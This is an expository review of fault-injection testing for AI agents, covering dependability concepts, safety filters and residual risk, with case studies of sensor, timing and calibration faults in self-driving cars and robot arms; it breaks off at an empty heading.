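# Testing AI agents under sensor faults, packet loss, adversarial perception and tool outages, and the case for a shared fault-injection harness

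## Fault injection, safety filters and residual risk

Fault injection means testing a computer system by breaking part of it on purpose. Engineers corrupt a memory cell, drop a network message or blur a camera image at a chosen place and time, then record what the system does next. Engineers developed the method to test fault-tolerant computers, and researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are learned systems that repeatedly observe a situation, decide what to do and act. Examples include a neural network that steers a car and a language model that books flights through software tools.

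An agent can only act on what it receives, so a test with clean inputs measures how well it works when every sensor, network link and outside service is working. Over months of real use, some of these will fail.

### Where a fault can enter

A small delivery robot on a pavement, for example, runs the cycle that *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes as common to most agents: observe, reason, act, update memory, and repeat until the task is over.

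The robot first reads its camera and wheel sensors, so mud on the lens gives it a false picture before it has decided anything. It also receives messages from a dispatch server, which can arrive late, twice or never. To plan a route, it calls a mapping service, which software developers would call a tool, meaning an outside program that the agent uses. The service may time out with an error message or return last year's map without warning. The robot then sends a command to the wheels, which a worn motor may carry out only in part. All of these steps depend on the clock. Each reading has a timestamp, and the robot combines readings on the assumption that they describe the same moment.

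A clock fault may have destroyed the ExoMars lander. According to *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018), the lander probably crashed because its software failed to allow for timing inconsistencies between its sensors. The software calculated that the lander was on the ground while it was still several kilometres above Mars. Neural networks also cause timing problems. Their outputs arrive with highly variable delays because developers build the software frameworks and accelerator chips for average speed rather than worst-case speed, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

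The loop also lets errors build up from one cycle to the next, and some actions cannot be undone. But a good reading in the next cycle may correct a bad one. Testers will miss both effects if they only play recorded video to the robot, because the recording stays the same however the robot steers. They need a closed-loop test, in which the agent's actions change what it observes next.

### From fault to failure

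Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that are interchangeable in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. A *failure* is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

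For the robot, the mud is the fault, the error is a position estimate that puts the kerb half a metre too far to the left, and the failure is a wheel dropping off the kerb. Many errors never cause a failure. A spare sensor may compensate, a later reading may overwrite the wrong value, or the robot may turn away before it reaches that stretch of kerb.

The chain continues from one component to the next. When the mapping service fails, that failure reaches the robot as a fault in a tool result. So whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In tests of agents, it makes sense to draw the boundary around the agent and its protections together, so that a mapping service outage is a fault, and a missed task or a broken safety rule is a failure.

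Avižienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious external fault, so their scheme covers both mud and a sticker that a vandal designed to confuse the camera. The two need different measurements, though, for reasons given below.

### What an experiment has to specify

*Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, a 1997 survey by Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, describes how engineers injected faults into hardware by attaching probes to a chip's pins or exposing the chip to heavy-ion radiation. They also injected faults in software by overwriting memory or changing a program's instructions, which costs less but cannot reach every part of the machine. In the survey's set-up, each fault has a type, a location and a time. An injector draws faults from a library while the system runs a workload, and a monitor records the result.

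Hutchison and colleagues applied the idea to robots. Each test case in their tool specifies a message type, a channel, a start and end time, a field within the message and the value to write there. The tool alters live messages as they pass, because a robot's control loop needs continuous feedback and stops behaving normally if testers feed it isolated made-up inputs. Over five years the group tested 17 systems and software libraries this way and analysed more than 150 of the bugs it found. Besides detecting crashes and hangs, the tool checks whether the robot breaks safety rules that the testers wrote beforehand, because a vehicle that exceeds its speed limit near people can do far more harm than one that stops when its software crashes.

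For an agent, a usable specification needs about seven entries. Here they are for the delivery robot:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Fault type | Blur on the camera image |
| Target | Front camera, before the image reaches the agent |
| Start | When the robot is two metres from a crossing |
| Duration | Five seconds |
| Severity | Level 3 of 5 on the test's own blur scale |
| Activation | A log entry confirming that blurred images reached the agent |
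| Matched fault-free run | Same route, traffic and starting position, no blur |

A fault can start on a timer or in response to an event. Hsueh and colleagues warn that a timer produces unpredictable effects because it triggers the fault regardless of what the system is doing at that moment. For example, blur on an empty pavement is a different test from blur at a crossing. Severity levels apply only within each test, so level 3 blur can't be compared with level 3 packet loss.

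Activation is the entry testers can most easily forget. For agents, it means that the injected fault reached the agent. A fault may never do so, for instance because the agent finishes before the fault begins or never calls the broken tool. Designers of the older hardware tools had already seen this problem. Messaline, a French injector in the 1997 survey, had a device at each injection point to sense whether the fault had become active.

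An activated fault does not always cause a failure. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, injected programming faults into OpenStack, a software platform for running clouds. Of 43 faults from a rule-based generator, 39 activated and 21 caused an observable failure. Of 79 faults written by language models, 77 activated and 44 caused one. A little under half of the activated faults therefore caused no observable failure, and the experiment could not establish whether OpenStack had absorbed them or the workload had not depended on the affected code. Some failures were detectable only by a separate check. In 7 of 23 runs with rule-based faults in OpenStack's compute service, an operation reported success although the resulting resource was unusable.

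Testers measure a fault's effect by comparing the faulty run with a fault-free one. One Swedish experiment in the 1997 survey did this in hardware, with one processor directly under the radiation source and a second as the reference. *CHAOS* (2026), a fault injector for simulated computer hardware, calls a fault "masked" when the final result is identical to that of a fault-free run. This test is usually too strict for agents, because a language model agent may take different steps on the same task even without a fault. Testers therefore have to repeat each condition many times and compare success rates.

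Cloud companies later took fault injection from the laboratory to live services, a practice known as chaos engineering. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a Netflix platform that generates and runs these tests. The earlier *Chaos Engineering* (2017) recommends starting with a hypothesis about the system's steady state, expressed in a measure that users would feel, such as new account signups per second. Measuring at the edge of the system in this way also suits agents, but testing on the live system is less suitable for agents that drive on public roads.

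### Average performance and the worst case

The simplest summary of such an experiment is *retained performance*, the success rate with the fault divided by the success rate without it. If the robot completes 80 of 100 deliveries with a clean lens and 60 of 100 with the blur, it retains 60/80, or 0.75. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio for language model agents and caps it at 1, so an agent that does better with the fault gets no extra credit.

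The figure depends heavily on how often the fault activates. If the blur reached the robot in only 50 of the 100 runs, and the other 50 succeeded at the usual 80 per cent, those unaffected runs account for 40 deliveries. The remaining 20 successes came from the 50 blurred runs, so the same data give a success rate under blur of 40 per cent and a retained performance of 0.5.

A ratio also hides the starting success rate. An agent that falls from 20 per cent to 18 per cent has a ratio of 0.9 and looks sturdier than the robot, though it fails at most tasks. A success rate also treats a robot that stops at the kerb the same as one that rolls into traffic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would likewise hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes that harm in the other 1 per cent.

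With several possible faults, one has to decide how to combine them. Let S₀ be the success rate without a fault, S(f) the success rate under fault f, and p(f) the share of all faults that are of kind f. Average retained performance under random faults is then

R(average) = Σ p(f) × S(f) / S₀

where the sum runs over every fault in the test set F. Rabanser and colleagues confine themselves to natural variation and accidental faults, for which an average is the sensible summary. They exclude attacks and give no adversarial version of the ratio, but one can build it by replacing the weighted sum with a minimum:

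R(worst) = min S(f) / S₀, over all f in F

Average and worst-case success rates can differ widely. Suppose a robot's lens can smudge in ten equally likely patterns, nine of them harmless and one that makes the robot fail every time. Its average success rate is 0.9 and its worst-case rate is 0. Weather will produce the bad pattern about one time in ten, but an opponent who knows about it will produce it every time.

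The worst case is only meaningful if F has limits, because an opponent who may do anything can disable the agent outright. It is also hard to measure, because testers try only some members of F, and the lowest value they find may be higher than the true worst case.

### Safety filters and the Simplex design

A *safety filter* is a separate component that checks each action an agent proposes before it reaches the motors, and blocks or replaces the action if it is unsafe. The classic form is the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), which describes a design for teams of agents in mission-critical engineering, traces Simplex to a 2001 paper by Sha.

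Nesti and colleagues describe a design with three parts. A high-performance controller, now often a neural network, normally runs the machine without any guarantee of safety. A safe controller can do much less, perhaps only brake, but engineers can analyse it fully. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the safe controller before the machine gets out of control. It switches back once the danger has passed, often with some margin so that control does not keep alternating between the two. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller need not match the learned one in function. This makes the design practical, because engineers can verify something simple and leave the complicated part unverified.

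The switching rule is difficult to design because the monitor has to act while the safe controller can still recover the machine. The rule therefore depends on knowing the region of attraction, which is the set of states from which a controller is certain to bring the system back to equilibrium. Nesti and colleagues used an estimate of that region for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm keeps upright. For a wheeled rover with a camera and laser scanner, they used a simpler safety envelope, with limits on variables such as speed and distance to obstacles. They report that the fallback prevented faults in the learned component from causing harm on both machines, which is encouraging, but they tested only two laboratory set-ups.

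If engineers can certify only a small part of the true safe region, the monitor will interrupt the learned controller when nothing is wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by computing the region during operation and choosing among several safe controllers. The design stayed safe under fault injection while shielding a controller trained by imitation. *GURU* applies the pattern outside robotics. Its learned agents make proposals, a validated solver or similar algorithm serves as the trusted fallback, and a rules engine chooses between them.

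The original design depends on a trusted monitor and a trusted fallback. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) relaxes the requirement that engineers verify the fallback in advance, but most versions keep it. Faults can make both the monitor and the fallback unreliable. If the monitor relies on the same muddy camera as the agent, it may approve a dangerous action because it receives the same bad data. A damaged motor changes how the machine responds, so the fallback may no longer be safe throughout the region for which engineers certified it. Stopping may also be the wrong fallback. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a sudden halt is hazardous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

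### What remains after the filter

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the safety filter and other protections have acted. Rabanser and colleagues use a classical definition of risk, the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. For a single kind of fault, one can break the probability into steps: how often the fault occurs, how often it reaches the agent, how often the agent then proposes something unsafe, and how often the filter lets that through.

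Suppose a fleet of delivery robots gets mud on its lenses 100 times a year. Half of those cases affect a decision, a fifth of the affected decisions are unsafe, and the safety filter misses one unsafe decision in ten. That leaves 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or one harmful event a year, which should then be weighted by severity. If the filter relies on the same muddy camera and misses half the unsafe decisions, the figure rises to five. The agent is the same in both cases, so its retained performance, measured without the filter, would also be the same.

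Fault injection can estimate the later steps in that product but not the first. Hsueh and colleagues state that it applies only to the faults that testers emulate and cannot supply measures such as the mean time between failures. The frequency of muddy lenses, for example, has to be estimated from records of real operation. Estimates for the later steps are often missing too. Al-Refai and colleagues complain that designers of robots and vehicles treat the filter as a backstop but rarely establish how often the planner proposes unsafe actions, or how the filter degrades when conditions change.

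They propose a common test harness with an interchangeable module for each field, so engineers could compare the residual risk of very different systems. The cases that follow, from self-driving cars to power grids, test that idea against researchers' measurements.

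## Sensor and timing faults in self-driving cars

A car on an American motorway covers more than 30 metres every second, so even a momentary fault can cause a crash. Most momentary faults do no harm, however, so the researchers who built the first fault injectors for driving had to decide which faults were worth simulating.

### The first injectors

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) ran an early tool, AVFI (Autonomous Vehicle Fault Injector), in CARLA, an open driving simulator. They tested a neural network that had learned to drive by imitation and used images from one camera on the bonnet. AVFI can alter readings from the camera or from the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. It can also flip bits in the hardware, add noise to the network's weights, or hold back the network's output for a chosen number of frames and then replay or drop it.

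AVFI measures the share of missions the car completes, its traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time between an injection and the first violation, which shows how long the car had to recover. In the first experiments, violations per kilometre rose markedly when the team delayed the network's commands. The longest delay mentioned is 30 frames, or two seconds at the simulator's 15 frames per second, which is a very long time for a moving car. AVFI describes these results as preliminary.

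In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) concentrated on when to inject a fault. They tested openpilot, a driver assistance program that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. They started with a hazard analysis called STPA, in which engineers list possible accidents and then work out which control actions could lead to them, and under what conditions. For example, accelerating is hazardous when the vehicle ahead is less than about two to three seconds away and the gap is closing. The injector waited for that condition before it fed in false data.

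The team compared these guided runs with an equal number in which the fault began at a random time:

| | Guided | Random time |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Runs in which the fault activated | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs that ended in a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per activated fault | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per run | 23.3% | 29.0% |

Rubaiyat and colleagues base their case for guided fault injection on the number of hazards per activated fault. Random timing produced more hazards per run, however, because about a third of the guided runs never met their trigger condition. Guided faults also stopped when their trigger condition lapsed, while random ones continued to the end of the run. The experiment therefore can't isolate the benefit of good timing, and the team asked for a larger comparison.

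Openpilot estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from both radar and camera, but its cruise control relies mainly on radar. In the runs, false camera distances caused no hazards, while false radar data caused hazards even when the camera distance was correct. When radar or camera data disappeared completely, openpilot alerted the driver and stopped controlling the car without first slowing it down. In the guided runs, 30.5 per cent of hazards came with no alert.

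In the weather tests, rain on the images led to a hazard in 130 of 140 activated guided faults, and fog led to none in 139. These results call for more caution because they come from a lane detector the researchers wrote as a substitute for openpilot's own vision software, which was not open source.

### How DriveFI chooses a fault

With colleagues at Nvidia, the group behind AVFI then automated the choice. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe DriveFI, an injector for two industrial driving systems, Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. It relies on a quantity they call the safety potential:

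δ = d(safe) − d(stop)

Here d(safe) is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d(stop) is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is above zero. A fault is critical if δ was above zero without it and falls to zero or below with it. DriveFI looks for such faults in five steps:

1. It simulates a drive without faults and records the software's variables in every frame.
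2. It fits a Bayesian network, a statistical model in which arrows show which variables influence which others. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software and run across three consecutive time steps. The training data include normal drives and drives with random faults.
3. For each recorded frame, it sets one variable to a false value, such as maximum throttle, and removes the arrows leading into that variable, because the fault now determines its value. Variables that the fault cannot influence keep their recorded values. The model then predicts the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle one step later.
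4. It calculates the stopping distance from that predicted state and works out δ again. If the result is zero or less, the fault goes on a list.
5. It runs the full simulation only for the faults on the list.

One of the team's examples shows why the exact frame matters. A car is accelerating on a motorway when another vehicle moves into its lane, cutting the safety potential δ from 20 metres to 2. At that moment the injector raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car speeds up, δ falls below zero, and even full braking can't prevent the crash. To cause this crash, a random injector would have to pick both the right variable and the right moment by chance.

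Most random faults disappear because the driving software recalculates its commands many times a second, combines data from several sensors and smooths out sudden changes. Often the car also has nothing nearby to hit. In one of the three Apollo drives, where all the other vehicles were in another lane, DriveFI found no critical fault in any frame. In the other two, the critical frames clustered where the software first detected a pedestrian, where the car started braking, and on bends with no vehicle ahead to follow.

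The team defined 41 types of fault, each of which could be injected into any of the 2,400 frames in one Apollo drive. Simulating all 98,400 possible injections at nine minutes each would take 615 days. DriveFI selected 561 faults across the three drives in under four hours, and simulating them took about 54 hours. Of those faults, 460 caused a hazard, nearly always an accident involving a pedestrian, and they were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames. The team found no hazard in 5,000 random experiments over several weeks.

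Two of these comparisons overstate the method's advantage. Jha and colleagues report a 3,690-fold speed-up, but that compares 615 days with the four hours of selection alone. Including the 54 hours of simulation reduces it to roughly 250-fold, without counting the runs that supplied the training data. In the random comparison, if 460 of the 295,200 possible faults in the three drives are hazardous, 5,000 random draws from the same list should hit at least seven or eight. The random experiments probably found none because many of them tested something else, including 2,400 bit flips in the processors running Nvidia's system. Hazards did appear without the method's guidance when the team held one chosen fault for many frames in a row, such as 30 frames of maximum throttle.

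DriveFI also starts late in the chain from fault to failure. It removes a pedestrian from the software's list of objects, but it can't show what kind of dirt on the lens would cause the software to miss one.

### Searching for the most likely failure

The most damaging faults may be extremely rare. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) search for the most likely path to a failure rather than any failure. They point out that testers can nearly always find some failure, for example by having another driver swerve into the car's lane too late for anyone to react.

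In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm controls everything random in the simulated environment. At each time step it picks a disturbance, such as a sensor error, a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next movement, and a probability model determines how likely that disturbance is. The algorithm earns the logarithm of that probability as its score and pays a heavy penalty if the run ends without a failure. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the best score goes to the most probable sequence that ends in failure:

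maximise Σ log p(xₜ), over all sequences of disturbances that end in a failure

where xₜ is the disturbance at time step t. Suppose a car crashes either after three sensor errors in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, or after a single freak error with a probability of 0.0001. The three errors together have a probability of 0.001, so the search prefers them, although the freak error is the shorter route to a crash.

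Lee and colleagues look for such sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences and devotes more of its later attempts to the promising ones. The method only has to control the simulator's random numbers and needs no knowledge of the system's internals.

The method comes from aviation. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace TCAS. They searched for the most likely near-collisions between two or three simulated aircraft and passed the results to the developers. They also built a differential version, which searches two simulators in parallel for the most likely situation in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. A car maker could use the same idea to check whether a software update has introduced a weakness.

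Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, adapted the method to driving perception. They added simulated rain to the lidar data from 123 clear-weather scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The search chose the rain rate and the random pattern at each step. A scene counted as a failure if the software lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or mispredicted its future position by more than 15 metres. In heavier rain (20 to 40 millimetres an hour), the search found failures in 51.2 per cent of scenes, while random sampling found them in 25.1 per cent. In lighter rain, the figures were 31.7 and 22.1 per cent.

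An existing method for attacking lidar detectors reached 69.1 per cent, but its local disturbances were about 200 times as large. Searching for likely failures can reveal much subtler problems. In a simpler demonstration, removing 15 laser points from the front of one vehicle made the software estimate that the vehicle was facing the opposite way and predict that it would drive in that direction.

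If a search of this kind finds no failures, that doesn't prove the system is safe, and its ranking of failures is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. Delecki and colleagues also used recordings, so their car could not brake or steer in response. They found errors in the software's perception of the road, some of which might never have led to a crash.

### Injecting false perceptions

A different approach is to ignore the cause of a perception error. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026; method first appeared in 2025) uses "hallucination" for any false picture of the surroundings that reaches the car's control software. In one example, an insect on a rear camera appeared as a giant fly in the software's all-round view. The injector edits the information passing from perception to control, so the same test applies whether the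 error began with an insect, a loose cable or a badly trained network.

The simulated car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights, while five vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 kilometres an hour. Nascimento and colleagues analysed 8,695 normal runs and 9,661 with injection switched on. They compared the odds of a collision, meaning the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without. The odds were about 1 to 100 in normal runs and 3.09 times as high with injection on. The effect varied by type:

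| False perception | Collision odds, relative to normal runs |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle goes undetected | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.92 |
| Vehicles appear rotated around the car | 2.52 |
| A non-existent vehicle appears | 2.23 |
| The information arrives late | 1.81 |
| Distances to the junction are wrong by a common proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The layout of the junction strongly affected these numbers. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees right raised the odds to 7.23 times normal, while rotating them left had no significant effect. Hiding or faking the third vehicle in the line reduced collisions. According to the paper, different starting positions or speeds would probably change these results.

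A bigger problem is that many runs counted as runs with injection contained no false perception. In half the settings, the simulator decided once at the start of each run whether the false perception would occur, with a probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent. These probabilities average about 18 per cent, so roughly four in five of these runs had none. The collision odds therefore probably understate the danger once a false perception is present. They do rise plausibly with the probability, from no significant change at 1 and 5 per cent to 8.53 times normal at 50 per cent.

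The reported distances are less credible. In normal runs the car came within 8.62 metres of the nearest vehicle on average, and in runs with a single draw at the start that distance was 1.73 metres shorter. But if only 18 per cent of those runs had a false perception, the average could have fallen by at most about 1.6 metres, even if the distance in each of them had fallen to zero. Some other difference between the two sets of runs must account for part of the drop.

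The team also replaced real perception software with simulator positions with some sensor error added, and used a simple controller that looks for gaps in traffic. This makes cause and effect easier to follow, but the figures describe only that controller at that junction.

### Losing a camera or a lidar

Apollo's perception software passes a list of objects to the planner, and a fault injector can easily edit that list. Many newer driving models are end-to-end, meaning that one network, sometimes including a language model, turns camera images directly into a planned path or steering commands. Such a model may have no list of objects, so testers have to corrupt the images and laser scans instead.

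Results on recorded drives can be misleading because the planner's mistakes have no consequences. In *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), a planner called BridgeAD had a collision rate on nuScenes of 0.09 per cent with all its cameras working, 0.22 per cent with only the front view, and still only 1.83 per cent with blank images. In closed-loop tests in CARLA, where mistakes affect the rest of the drive, it succeeded on only 22.73 per cent of routes, even with working cameras.

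The choice of measure also matters, because a planned path can stay close to the correct one on average and still pass through another car. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) compares language-driven models with two conventional end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, under camera and lidar corruption. The conventional planners kept their average path error low but did badly on collisions. Their relative collision score reached 907.69 per cent in extreme weather, while the language-driven models stayed between 100 and 200 per cent.

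*Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) reports closed-loop tests of a camera-based driving network in the CARLA simulator, in heavy fog and night-time glare. Adding information from a thermal camera, without retraining the network, raised the success rate by 38.7 to 44.1 percentage points and cut collisions about tenfold. The network must therefore have failed in at least 38.7 per cent of the tests without the thermal camera, but these figures don't show how many of those failures were due to the fog and glare. The experiment still needs repeating on a real road with a calibrated thermal camera.

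A fair test of sensor loss also has to specify when the loss begins. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) tests each CARLA route with the camera, the lidar, or both corrupted for the whole route. This shows whether a car can drive with a bad sensor, but not how it responds when a working sensor suddenly fails. The open toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) can test that response because it injects faults in bursts, with clean frames before and after. It grades most faults from mild to extreme. It allows only one fault per frame, although some combine several effects.

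### When commands arrive late

Even with perfect sensors, a driving model can act on outdated data because it takes time to compute. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested several versions of an end-to-end driving network with added delay. With up to 100 milliseconds of extra delay, the car completed between 91.65 and 100 per cent of its routes. At 150 milliseconds collisions rose sharply, and at 200 milliseconds the completion rate fell to between 0 and 8.35 per cent, so a test at 100 milliseconds alone would have made these networks look robust.

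How much delay a self-driving car can tolerate depends on its task. At the junction that Nascimento and colleagues simulated, a delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one. The car probably tolerated the shorter delay because it only had to choose its speed and find a gap in traffic. A car that steers using late images drifts out of its lane at much shorter delays.

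Many published scores for language-guided driving don't account for the time the model takes to respond. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li et al., 2026) notes that the public versions of several such agents slow the simulator down or repeat old commands while the model runs. A simulator that waits for the model removes a timing fault that would occur on a real road. Other models have only been tested on recorded data, where a slow answer doesn't affect what happens next.

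Measurements in real vehicles show how easily developers can underestimate delay. A field experiment in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) set a limit of 1.2 seconds for each plan from a driving model called DriveVA. The model's computing time met the limit, but the whole process, including the input stage and the publishing of the plan, took a median of 1.50 seconds over 622 plans, and every plan was late. Developers can therefore reject a model if its computing time alone exceeds the limit, but they have to measure the whole process to know that a model is fast enough.

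General-purpose language models are slower still. In *DrivingBench* (2026), several of them drove a real Toyota Corolla by calling software tools, and the car kept moving while they worked on their next answer. The median time between one tool call and the next movement command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. When the car accepted a command from Astra, it had typically travelled about 4 metres since the last image the model had seen.

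Stopping between commands avoids some of this, but it makes steering worse. The Corolla's power steering turns the wheels only once the car is rolling, so a steering change took a median of 4.0 seconds from a standstill and 1.9 seconds on the move. Fable drove this way and lost steering ability, especially at turns. A fallback that stops this car whenever the model is slow would therefore also slow its steering.

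### A fatal crash and the tests

Jha and colleagues compare their DriveFI simulations with a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. The Tesla was following another vehicle, which changed lanes and revealed a second vehicle ahead. Autopilot accelerated towards the permitted speed and recognised the second vehicle too late. Jha and colleagues attribute the crash to a design problem in perception and add that a temporary fault that delayed recognition could have had the same result.

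DriveFI can reportedly recreate this kind of situation. Such a test could have shown engineers that a late detection at that moment would be deadly, but not that Autopilot's detection was in fact late, because DriveFI inserts the error itself. To find that out, testers would have had to run the unmodified software in a scenario where the leading vehicle pulls aside to reveal another. None of the five scenarios in the openpilot study includes this, since each has just one vehicle ahead.

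Incident records can help testers choose such scenarios. Rubaiyat and colleagues cite an analysis of reports to the California Department of Motor Vehicles that traced about 44 per cent of disengagements to perception and machine learning. A disengagement occurs when a self-driving system hands over control or a human takes it. Nascimento and colleagues examined crash reports to the US road safety regulator from 2021 to 2025 and found that junctions were the most common location among those involving moving vehicles and alleged injuries. Neither result gives the rate of faults per kilometre needed to estimate residual risk, because the crash reports don't record how far the vehicles drove without incident.

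The experiments also concentrate on faults inside the car or in its view of the road. AVFI comes closest to testing an infrastructure fault, since its possible image faults include broken road signs. Simulating one car with one faulty sensor would not reproduce a power cut that darkens every traffic light in a district, because many cars would meet the dark lights at once and all their sensors might be working perfectly.

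## Camera, calibration and joint-sensor faults in robot arms

Robot arms share some faults with self-driving cars, but the faults tend to last longer on an arm. A misaligned camera, a calibration error or a worn gripper goes uncorrected until somebody notices it, and the arm may repeat the same mistake on every task until then.

### How a model moves an arm

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements. The images usually come from one fixed camera facing the workspace, and often also from a second on the arm's wrist. Many models also use position readings from the arm itself, which roboticists call proprioception.

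The model predicts a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, and the arm carries out some or all of it before the model receives new images. OpenVLA-OFT, an open model that appears in all three benchmarks below, predicts eight movements at a time, so at 20 commands a second the arm moves for 0.4 seconds without new images. Each movement is normally relative, for example two centimetres to the left, and a separate controller uses the joint sensors to drive the motors.

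LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for such models. The benchmarks use 40 of them, in four groups of ten. In the Spatial tasks, the robot arm moves the same bowl from different places. In the Object tasks, it puts different groceries in a basket, and in the Goal tasks, it is given different goals in one scene. The fourth group, LIBERO-10, has longer tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. A program scores each run as a success or a failure by checking whether the objects end up where they should.

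### Seven changes to the scene and the input

The best open models complete 93 to 98 per cent of the standard tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of that success depends on familiar conditions by varying seven factors: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of instructions, lighting, background and image noise. They generated 14,000 task variants and dropped those that all or most of their baseline models solved, leaving 10,030.

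In the headline result, success fell from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent, but the models differed widely. When the fixed camera moved, six of the ten models succeeded on less than 17 per cent of tasks, while the other four succeeded on 58 to 66 per cent. Changing the starting pose lowered every model's score, and the best was 50.3 per cent.

A wrist camera explains part of the difference. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7 per cent when the fixed camera was moved, while a version without the wrist camera scored 16.8 per cent. Three models still succeeded on 43 to 67 per cent of tasks when their fixed camera showed only black. But π0 fell to 15.8 per cent when the fixed camera was moved, even though it also has a wrist camera.

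A high score under a fault can also mean that the model ignores the faulty input. Rewriting the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 15.6 percentage points. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instructions altogether, success on the Object tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different item from the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm went for the original item in nearly every case they examined. The model had apparently learned to select the item based on how the scene looked.

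They also tested OpenVLA-OFT with two changes at once. Their measure is a covariance between the two changes among successful runs, and a little algebra shows that it is negative exactly when

R(both) < R(first) × R(second)

where R is retained performance. The result was consistently negative. If a moved camera alone leaves 0.6 of normal performance and poor light alone leaves 0.9, for example, the two together would leave less than 0.54. The two benchmarks below inject one fault at a time, so they probably understate what happens to an arm with several things wrong.

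### Changing only the robot

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks fixed and changed only the robot's hardware and set-up. It varied eleven properties at five severity levels and tested nine models, with 500 episodes per condition and 881,500 in total. Average success across the eight models that ran all four groups of tasks fell from 0.932 without a fault to 0.767 at level 3 and 0.509 at level 5.

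Dividing each level's success rate by 0.932 gives retained performance of 0.981, 0.907, 0.823, 0.635 and 0.546 from level 1 to level 5. The level 3 average covers very different results:

| Fault at level 3 | Visible in the images? | Success rate | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera moved 20° around the workspace and 20% nearer or farther | Yes | 0.448 | 0.48 |
| Fixed camera twisted by 10° | Yes | 0.596 | 0.64 |
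| Robot base moved 5 cm and turned 10° | Yes | 0.692 | 0.74 |
| Commands carried out in a frame rotated by 10° | No | 0.752 | 0.81 |
| Gripper pads 15% too large or too small | Only close up | 0.846 | 0.91 |
| Wrist camera twisted by 4° and shifted 10 mm | Yes | 0.890 | 0.95 |
| Movements 20% too strong or too weak | No | 0.908 | 0.97 |
| Reported arm position wrong by about 10 mm and 2° | No | 0.931 | 1.00 |

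Cui and colleagues point out that runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so these averages are less certain than the number of runs suggests. Treating all 168,000 runs at level 3 as independent would give a 95 per cent interval of 0.765 to 0.769 for the success rate, but treating the 40 tasks as the independent units widens it to 0.742 to 0.789.

They also checked whether the faults made the tasks impossible. For the rotated commands, they replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation added. These succeeded about as often as replays on a healthy robot, so a controller that knew about the fault could have done the tasks. In about 5 per cent of the episodes with an altered camera, a necessary object never came into that camera's view, which is too rare to explain the large drops in success. On the Goal tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 0.23 at level 4 of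 the camera-position fault, although every necessary object remained visible.

### Two benchmarks that disagree

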